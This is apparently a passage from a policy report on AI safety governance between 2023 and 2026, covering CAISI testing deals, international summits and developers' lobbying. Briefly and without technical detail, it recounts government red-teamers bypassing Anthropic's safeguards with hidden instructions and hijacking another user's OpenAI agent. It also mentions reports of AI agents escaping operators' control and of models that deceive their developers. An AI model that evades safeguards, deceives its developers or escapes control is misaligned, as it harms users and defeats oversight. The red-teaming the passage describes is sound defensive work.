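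The case is weaker for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Biden's order had covered models that might evade human control through deception, and the companies had promised in 2023 to test whether a model could copy itself. The centre's list includes neither. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify tests for a danger that has not yet caused obvious harm, which is when testing is most useful. No other federal body had the centre's access to unreleased models, so anything it did not examine before release was likely to go without a federal test.

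The centre may have started to return to this subject. NIST's recent news listings include guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents that could occur while developers train and evaluate very advanced systems. By then, reports of AI agents escaping their operators' control had made the risk much easier to demonstrate.

### The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute. These accounts are the best evidence that cooperation did not stop after the reversal. The work began under Biden and continued through the change of president, the director's departure and the renaming.

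Anthropic's relationship with the testers began with consultations and grew into access to the company's systems at several stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CyberScoop reported that the testers had found ways to slip hidden instructions past the protections on Anthropic's Claude models, as well as a general method of getting around the company's safeguards. Anthropic considered the second problem serious enough to rebuild the structure of its safeguards instead of patching them.

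OpenAI had the testers examine an AI agent that can operate a computer and use websites on a customer's behalf. They reported two weaknesses that the company had not known about. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections would prevent attackers from exploiting them. But the testers combined the weaknesses with a known technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the work as a way to build more secure products. Between May and August, British testers also worked with OpenAI on safeguards against the use of its models to make biological weapons.

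These accounts come from the participants, who could choose what to publish, and both companies benefit from looking responsible. Still, the details are more convincing than a general statement of partnership would be, because a company gains little by revealing that its engineers had dismissed a serious flaw. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credited the joint research with concrete security improvements at both companies.

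NIST described the work as protecting American companies from security threats, under instructions in Trump's AI Action Plan. Under Biden, the institute had presented much the same work as AI safety. The new description probably helped the testing continue, because an administration that disliked the word "safety" could support it as a service to industry. The UK AI Security Institute said the work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems, and neither purpose depended on who was president.

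In return, government specialists in cyberattacks and weapons spent months looking for flaws in the companies' products and privately reported what they found. A developer might want this help even if no official had asked for a public promise, which helps explain why this form of cooperation survived when the White House stopped asking for them.

### More companies sign in 2026

On 5 May 2026, the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI had no testing agreement when Biden's reporting duty ended. The announcement did not include Meta.

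The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST said the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. Specialists from other parts of government could take part through a task force on AI and national security.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total appears to include tests of models already released as well. NIST did not break it down by company or year, but the first agreements were less than five months old when Trump took office, so the centre probably did most of these evaluations after the reversal.

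Alarm about cyberattacks was a major reason for the new agreements. The Washington Examiner linked the push for oversight to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had worried Trump's technology advisers. Companies also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had agreed to let the military use their AI in classified systems. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon after resisting demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

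It is hard to say how voluntary the new testing agreements were. No law required them, but a company that wanted defence contracts would have found it awkward to refuse a request from the Commerce Department. The same was true under Biden, though the government was then a smaller customer for frontier AI.

Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute at the same time. With the American centre, it planned to develop better methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse in tests, including shared datasets and procedures. Its work with the British institute would cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The last subject was not among the American centre's tasks, so the British institute would cover part of what the narrower American mandate had left out.

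### The consortium goes quiet and returns

The consortium was much less active than the testing programme. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from its name, and said it would focus on measurement, innovation and AI adoption. This was the first news of the group in some time, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and NIST had published no records of its meetings or achievements.

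NIST's statements suggest that much of the work had stopped. In July 2026, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that activities should "resume in earnest" in August. It also said it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which had evidently lapsed even though its subject was one of the administration's stated priorities.

The consortium now has six groups, working on subjects that include draft testing standards, evaluation methods and templates for documenting models. One group will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on problems including misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Misinformation therefore remains a subject of federal research, but the stated goal of this work is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

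The amended consortium agreement tightly limits what members can say in public. It gives them one approved statement about the consortium and requires them to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST has a legitimate reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement. But rules this broad may also discourage members from criticising the work, and they give members less of the public credit that made joint commitments attractive under Biden.

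Testing continued under non-binding memoranda because both the companies and the government wanted the results. The consortium became mostly inactive, even though its members had signed contracts. The contracts could keep it in existence but could not make officials hold meetings.

### The dispute over British testing

American and British testers had worked together since the first agreements, most recently on Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them.

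The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked for a US review of models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico reported the request on 24 September 2026, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

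The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American networks, and the government would want time to repair them before more people had access. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing such risks after a series of incidents. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its testers had handled unreleased American models for about two years. That history of joint testing also fits poorly with the claim of a settled policy.

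Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1, a model available only to selected US organisations, from the British institute, and said it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then launched new models on 22 September, the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted one to the institute. The companies did not publicly explain their decisions, so it is uncertain how far the request influenced them.

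Testing a model after release is a poor substitute for testing it beforehand. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that the British institute could still find flaws once a model was on the market, but would miss the period before launch when the developer can change the safeguards. The delay was also harmful because the British institute is much larger than the American centre, which receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

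On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The dispute had been public for less than three weeks, but it showed that the government could interrupt cooperation without a law. Its informal request in September 2026 kept British testers out for a time, using the same influence that had opened models to them under Biden.

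### Who the testers answer to

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The new name did not change the centre's tasks, and a change in its management mattered more.

On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office had also made the request to hold models back from Britain.

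The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a similar account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports differ on how formal the arrangement was, but both describe authority moving from the Commerce Department to the president's staff.

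A White House official told The Information that the move would solve coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre takes part in the voluntary 30-day review of new models that the White House introduced in 2026, which is a practical reason to bring its leaders closer to the people who run AI policy. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move might also bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that political officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry.

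Neither report contains an example of anyone changing a test result, but the arrangement could still affect how developers behave. NIST had no stake in the outcome of a test, whereas the White House decides which companies to praise, punish, or help with power supplies and permits. A company in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was in 2026, might hesitate to show officials an unreleased model's worst behaviour, while one the administration favours might expect officials to judge its results leniently. Either reaction would make the tests less useful, even if the testers remained scrupulous.

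The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, led the centre when it announced the May agreements but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Developers can work with the centre while it has no permanent director, as they did after Elizabeth Kelly left, but they cannot be sure that the next director will honour informal understandings about how the centre treats their secrets.

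The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely certain systems performed were no longer appearing. However, NIST's news list shows that the centre has issued guidance under its newest name, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on how to measure the extra help that an advanced model gives to someone attempting a task. The centre seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models, rather than all of its work.

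Even before that, the results the centre published in 2026 mostly concerned Chinese systems, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The 2024 report on o1 had let outsiders see how an American model performed before its release. Private reports can help the developer that receives them, but competitors and independent researchers cannot learn from them or check whether the developer acted on the advice.

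OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems under a single national framework, which would also spare the company from dealing with different rules in many states. OpenAI clearly stands to gain from this, but the centre's limited resources are a real problem. By May 2026, five leading American developers had agreed to submit models to the centre, which had a budget of $10 million a year.

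## The Paris summit and the international meetings that followed

Government testers deal with one company at a time and mostly in private, while the international AI summits brought rival developers together in public. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments knew that its competitors were making the same promises and faced the same deadline, the summit in France, where they could also expect an audience. In a UK government press release issued at Seoul, one signatory looked forward to discussing its framework "alongside other companies" at the French summit.

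According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments aimed to draft proposals on severe AI risks by the same date, together with companies, academics and civil society groups.

The only possible penalty for a company that missed the deadline was embarrassment. Companies were still joining the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit, and the UK government added further organisations to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

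### How France widened the agenda

France had decided to move the summit's focus away from safety months before the US election of November 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that governments were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May of that year. South Korea had also dropped "safety" from the name of its summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda.

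Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, explained the French position in July. A commission appointed by the French government had largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype. It suspected that the United States was using those dangers to justify barriers that protected American companies. For example, Executive Order 14110 required American providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which the commission saw as a way to slow foreign competitors and spy on them. France also had its own developer, Mistral, to consider, and Pouget warned that other countries would need convincing that France was not just protecting a national champion.

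Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission, organised the summit as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. In July 2024 she told the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that there should be no further voluntary commitments from companies. She thought the earlier summits had done well to obtain such commitments, but that governments now had to take stock of them and move on to "concrete actions". She also thought the word "safety" drew attention to risks and held people back. In the same interview she said she did not know how the US election would turn out.

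Bouverot argued against more promises, with good reason, because outsiders could only take the companies' word that they were keeping them. She wanted technical standards instead, and for companies to publish how well they met them. Wang and colleagues later made a similar complaint about the White House commitments. But the Paris summit produced no new promises on severe risks and no way to check the old ones.

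By November 2024, working groups had spent five months on five subjects: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, according to a French note to other EU members, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024). Safety belonged mainly under "trust", and Euronews (2025) reported that South Korea and Britain, the hosts of the two earlier summits, led that group. France hoped for three main results, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities: a platform to help more countries build AI, better information on AI's environmental effects, and a clearer division of labour among international bodies.

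### Vance's speech

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit at Bletchley Park to about 100 people. France also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

On the second day, Vance told the leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, stay free of ideological bias and create jobs. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He criticised European rules on online content and data protection, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He added that the future of AI would not be won by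 "hand-wringing about safety", a line that headed the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the free-market think tank R Street welcomed the speech as a rejection of European caution and a defence of entrepreneurs. Vance did not ask companies to withdraw their safety promises or stop testing, but he made it plain that their own government would give them no credit for keeping those promises. Under Biden, public credit had been much of what Washington could offer in return for a promise. A month later, OpenAI sent the administration policy proposals that avoided the word "safety" altogether, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* noted.

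Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke. She too talked mostly about opportunity, and announced public money that would bring a European investment drive to €200 billion. The think tank CSIS observed in *France's AI Action Summit* that Vance and Macron agreed on putting less weight on risks and more on investment. The US and the EU disagreed about regulation, but hardly any leader on the main stage argued for more attention to severe risks.

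### The statement and the two refusals

The governments' final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers access to AI, competition, work, energy and international cooperation. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which in diplomatic language means acknowledging the commitments without endorsing them. The signatories did not ask whether companies had kept the commitments, although the deadline had just arrived.

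CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China. The United States and Britain did not.

The US government declined to give its reasons for not signing the summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. By contrast, the British minister Baroness Twycross (2025) told a member of the House of Lords that her government had agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

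Downing Street denied that Britain was following America's lead, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to see what in the text the government could disagree with, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. His doubt is reasonable, because a government whose only objection was that a non-binding statement lacked substance could still have signed it, and Britain did sign other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A wish to stay aligned with Washington may have played some part. But the official reason fits what Britain did next. Within days it renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute, and it went on testing American models.

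### What the companies did in Paris

No leading American developer is on the list of signatories, and the only AI company on it is Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. Developers had made their promises at the earlier summits in separate texts, so their absence from this list was not in itself a retreat. But Paris produced no new company text on severe risks. The closest thing to a joint corporate undertaking was an environmental coalition for sustainable AI, which was meant to bring together leading companies in the sector, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework*.

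Many of the Seoul signatories had published their frameworks by then, but according to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the summit. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products. This was a rational choice given an audience of investors and an American vice president who had no interest in safety, but it meant that heads of government did not hear the discussion promised at Seoul.

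The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body, hosted a smaller side event called "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes a ten-person panel on the core components of a safety framework, the open questions about designing and applying one, and possible steps towards common global standards. The companies were therefore still comparing their methods, at a meeting they had organised themselves. However, a side event brings much less publicity than a summit stage, so a company that did poorly in the comparison had less to fear.

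About 100 side events took place over ten days, some on the possible loss of human control over AI. A week before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred contributors had published the first International AI Safety Report. It surveyed the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, so leaders who wanted to discuss severe risks had material to draw on.

### How much of the change came from Washington

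Vance's speech came too late to have removed safety from the summit's agenda. France had ruled out new company promises by July 2024, while Biden was president. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU member states discussed drafts of the statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and that the Commission submitted the final version on 4 February, a week before the speech. The safety paragraph in the version circulated on 7 February, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is identical to the one that governments adopted.

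French officials might have softened the summit declaration in January to gain the new US administration's support. If so, it is odd that they kept the passages on inclusion, gender equality and the environment. The United States refused to sign the declaration because it disliked the text.

The 2025 reversal took away the developers' most important official audience. An administration like Biden's could have praised the companies that met the Seoul deadline, asked the others when they would follow, and perhaps brought US companies together for an announcement in Paris. The lack of recognition for companies that had kept their word was therefore largely the result of American policy. France would probably still have declined to seek new promises, so the absence of a company text was mostly its decision.

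### Arguments over the wider agenda

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Both had reason to be impatient, because models had become far more capable in the fifteen months since the Bletchley summit, while governments had stopped asking developers for anything new.

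Others thought the earlier summits had been too narrow. An analysis published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, called the turn from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones a "leap forward". Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, warned in Paris that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years, as reported in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Bouverot said that people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia kept asking her how they could take part in AI at all. Pouget pointed out that many countries worried most about missing AI's benefits.

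These are good reasons to hold a summit on jobs and access, but weaker reasons to drop the work with developers, which needed only a few companies and governments and would have taken little time. The working group on trust was an obvious place to review the frameworks one by one, since its leaders, Britain and South Korea, had obtained the promises. Some European officials, however, told CSIS that because of the lack of results they were thinking of asking for no more summits.

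### New Delhi, February 2026

The series continued with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. This time the United States endorsed the governments' declaration, as did China, every other G7 member and most of the countries present, 89 in all along with the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The non-binding declaration covers skills, access, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI, science and economic growth.

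Developers also signed another common text. On 19 February, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced a voluntary framework that leading global and Indian companies had adopted (The Free Press Journal, *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'*, 2026). The Indian signatories included the start-ups Sarvam and Soket (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

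In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) described two promises that companies made. They would publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also test their models better in languages and cultures that developers had neglected, especially in the Global South.

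Both promises are useful, and the second has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language in which the developer has hardly tested it. But they require much less of a company than the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks it cannot contain, which could mean giving up a product. The New Delhi promises mostly match what a company would do to win customers. Anthropic, for instance, said at the summit that India had become its second-largest market.

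| Summit | What developers promised together | US position on the governments' text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To open models to government testing before release | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing new on severe risks | Refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To publish usage data and test in more languages | Endorsed |

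The United States again supported the summit declaration in New Delhi, but the summit did not return to severe risks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech there. He urged other countries to build on American technology, arguing that this would make them independent sooner than trying to make everything themselves. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. The administration was evidently still willing to sign a broad summit declaration when the host was a commercial partner and the text placed no burden on American companies.

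Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) describes the whole summit series as shifting gradually from existential risks to the effects AI already has.

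In practice, developers lost a fixed deadline for their work on severe risks. The companies at the Seoul summit had known when their frameworks were due and who expected them, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit set another date.

### The network of safety institutes

Government testers kept up their own international meetings, which attracted far less attention than the summits. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to their mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they aimed to advance the science of AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems.

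In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the network's priorities. Britain became the coordinator. All the founding members stayed, including the United States, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name probably made it easier for American officials to remain, since their government had removed the word "safety" from the name of its own institute.

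The network continued its technical work. In 2026 it met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference and with industry present, and completed its first joint guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose tests that fit the question, keep results comparable, record what happened, and draw out a model's full ability, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The guidance builds on earlier work by NIST, so American methods still shape the common approach. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

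Common methods matter for competition between developers because, without them, each company can cite whichever institute's result is most favorable to it. When institutes measure a danger the same way, a company that holds back a risky model can at least see whether its rivals' models pose the same risk. But evaluators cannot compare models they have not received, and the network has no power to obtain them. Even Britain, which coordinates the network, went without some new American models for a time in autumn 2026.

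## How developers' public positions on safety changed and diverged

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI developers publicly asked governments to supervise them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, Anthropic and the president of OpenAI were giving tens of millions of dollars to opposing sides in a political fight over AI regulation.

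Public positions affect cooperation because a company that asks for a rule tells its rivals that it would accept the rule's burdens. When several companies ask for the same rule, each has some assurance that the others will not take advantage of its caution. They lose that assurance when some of them start describing the rule as a threat to the country.

### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

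At the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. He also wanted the most powerful models to meet a set of safety requirements, according to the official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. According to an Associated Press account carried by the Star Herald, he proposed that a US or global agency issue the licences and be able to "take that license away".

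Even then, developers shared a general wish for oversight but disagreed on the details. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the third witness, told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". OpenAI favoured licensing, and a licence would have been easier for it to obtain than for a start-up without lawyers or a testing team.

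Altman testified to Congress on 8 May 2025 for the first time in two years. The Senate Commerce Committee called the hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking Biden's executive order. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the executives of AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

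The full transcript, published by Lima-Strong (2025) on Tech Policy Press, is more mixed than these answers suggest. Cruz had asked Altman about government approval, but Lima-Strong writes in the introduction that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. The two requirements differ because a law can require a company to test a model without making it wait for permission. A few minutes later, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far as he learned "more about how the world works". He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk.

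On licensing, though, Altman had reversed his advice. In 2023 he had proposed requiring a licence to develop and release the most capable models. A licence is a form of prior approval, which he called disastrous in 2025 when Cruz asked about it. Cruz's question was not limited to the most capable models, but Altman did not point out that difference.

Altman's emphasis had also changed. He used the word "safety" six times in his opening statement in 2023 and not at all in his spoken opening in 2025, which he spent on infrastructure, American leadership and his childhood as a "computer nerd" in St. Louis. The omission is less significant than it seems, because he had left the basics to his written testimony.

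The two audiences wanted different things. In 2023 senators from both parties said they had failed to regulate social media in time and did not want to repeat the mistake. The 2025 hearing was about beating China, and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential to Altman. OpenAI also needed more from the government in 2025, above all permits and electricity. More than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and Altman had visited the Stargate construction site in Abilene, Texas, the day before the hearing.

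The change of president cannot explain all of this, because OpenAI had begun to resist binding rules while Biden was in office. In August 2024 it opposed California's bill on severe risks from large models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. By spring 2025 it was asking for very little federal regulation.

### What developers asked for in March 2025

The White House invited public comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan between 6 February and 15 March 2025 and later published 10,068 of them. Because the developers were all answering the same request in the same few weeks, their comments are easier to compare than speeches or blog posts.

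In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the journalist Casey Newton counted how often the companies used the word "safety" in their submissions. OpenAI and Google each used it once in more than a dozen pages, Meta did not use it, and Anthropic used it only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, by contrast, had found that OpenAI did not use the word at all. Newton disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, which is a good reason to treat his opinion of the company with caution, but anyone can repeat the count.

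Newton concluded that the companies had thoroughly absorbed Vance's warning in Paris against "hand-wringing about safety" and had used the opportunity to ask for things they had long wanted. OpenAI asked the government to affirm that developers may train models on copyrighted material, and argued that otherwise China would win the race. Google did not want developers to be responsible for what customers do with their models. Meta opposed export controls on models whose weights anyone can download.

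Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study, tried to measure the arguments in the comments instead of single words. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort each comment by the kind of person or organisation that sent it. The model then chose a primary and a secondary label from six "worldviews":

- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules;
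- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness, transparency and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who want models and data to be freely available;
- safety advocates, who worry most about catastrophic and long-term risks;
- public interest AI, which covers rights, inclusion and the public good;
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset.

To check the method, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched for about 99% of the senders and about 85% of the worldviews. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely themselves.

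Researchers found that the industry agreed on American leadership and light regulation but on little else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards faster AI development, while older suppliers to business, such as IBM and Microsoft, put more weight on trust and documentation. Very few companies argued mainly for safety. Anthropic was the most notable of these, and the researchers also included the chipmaker Intel because of its proposals for secure hardware.

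The table combines Newton's counts with the worldviews that Carvão and colleagues saw in each company's submission. The last row covers the Frontier Model Forum, which sent its own comment.

| Submission | Uses of "safety" | Worldviews | Some of the main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | Accelerationist | Federal law that overrides state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted material |
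| Google | 1 | Accelerationist; responsible AI | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models; no liability for customers' misuse |
| Meta | 0 | Accelerationist; open AI | No export controls on open models; relief from differing state laws |
| Anthropic | Only in the institute's name | Safety; national security | Required tests for national security risks; stricter export controls |
| Frontier Model Forum | 8 | Not among the 45 read closely | Government testing; research on evaluation; ties with foreign institutes |

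Agreement between two language models does not prove that either is right, since they may make the same mistakes. The instructions the researchers gave the model are a bigger problem. The model had to classify any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition as national security, even if the comment also discussed managing risk. A company that had started making its safety arguments in terms of national security could therefore lose its safety label, although safety could still appear as the second label. The close reading partly corrects for this, because the researchers recognised Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk.

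### The Forum's submission and the limits of counting words

The Frontier Model Forum submitted its *FMF Response* (2025) to the White House on 14 March on behalf of six member companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The document is only a few pages long, but it uses the word "safety" eight times, more than the OpenAI, Google and Meta submissions combined. Five of those uses are in the phrase "national security and public safety", which could be acceptable even to officials who disliked AI safety.

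A month after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, the Forum told the administration that the science of AI security and safety was still young. It asked the government to keep investing in ways to measure what models can do and manage the worst risks. It also asked for voluntary programmes in which government experts could test models before and after release, and for closer work with foreign testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute.

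Google, Meta and OpenAI were thus supporting government testing through the Forum while barely mentioning safety in their own names. They probably used their own letters for requests that competitors might not share, such as Meta's on open models, and left severe risks to the Forum, which exists to speak about them. But the Forum could ask only for what six competitors would all accept, and everything it asked of developers was voluntary. Anthropic went further in its own submission, writing that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test" for them.

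Anthropic's letter is also the best evidence that word counts are an unreliable measure of concern about safety. Anthropic used the word "safety" hardly more than Meta did, but it asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, agree with developers on comprehensive tests of powerful models, and help protect their laboratories against theft. It supported these requests with its own finding that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Newton compared the approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

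Companies tailor their letters to their readers, who in March 2025 had just told them which word to avoid. Newton's count also cannot show how much any company had changed, because it covers a single month and does not include the same companies' letters to the Biden administration.

The change of vocabulary to "security" allowed developers to keep asking for tests of dangers such as stolen weights, cyberattacks and help with weapons. But the word fits poorly when a model deceives its developer or harms a lonely user, since neither case requires an adversary. Developers who spoke only of security gave the administration little reason to test for such problems, and the testing centre soon left them off its list of priorities.

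### The break over state laws

Developers disagreed most openly over whether states should be allowed to regulate them. In their March submissions, OpenAI, Google and Meta had complained about differing state laws, and OpenAI and Google had asked for federal law to override them. In June 2025, as Congress debated the moratorium on state AI laws, Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that the measure was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead.

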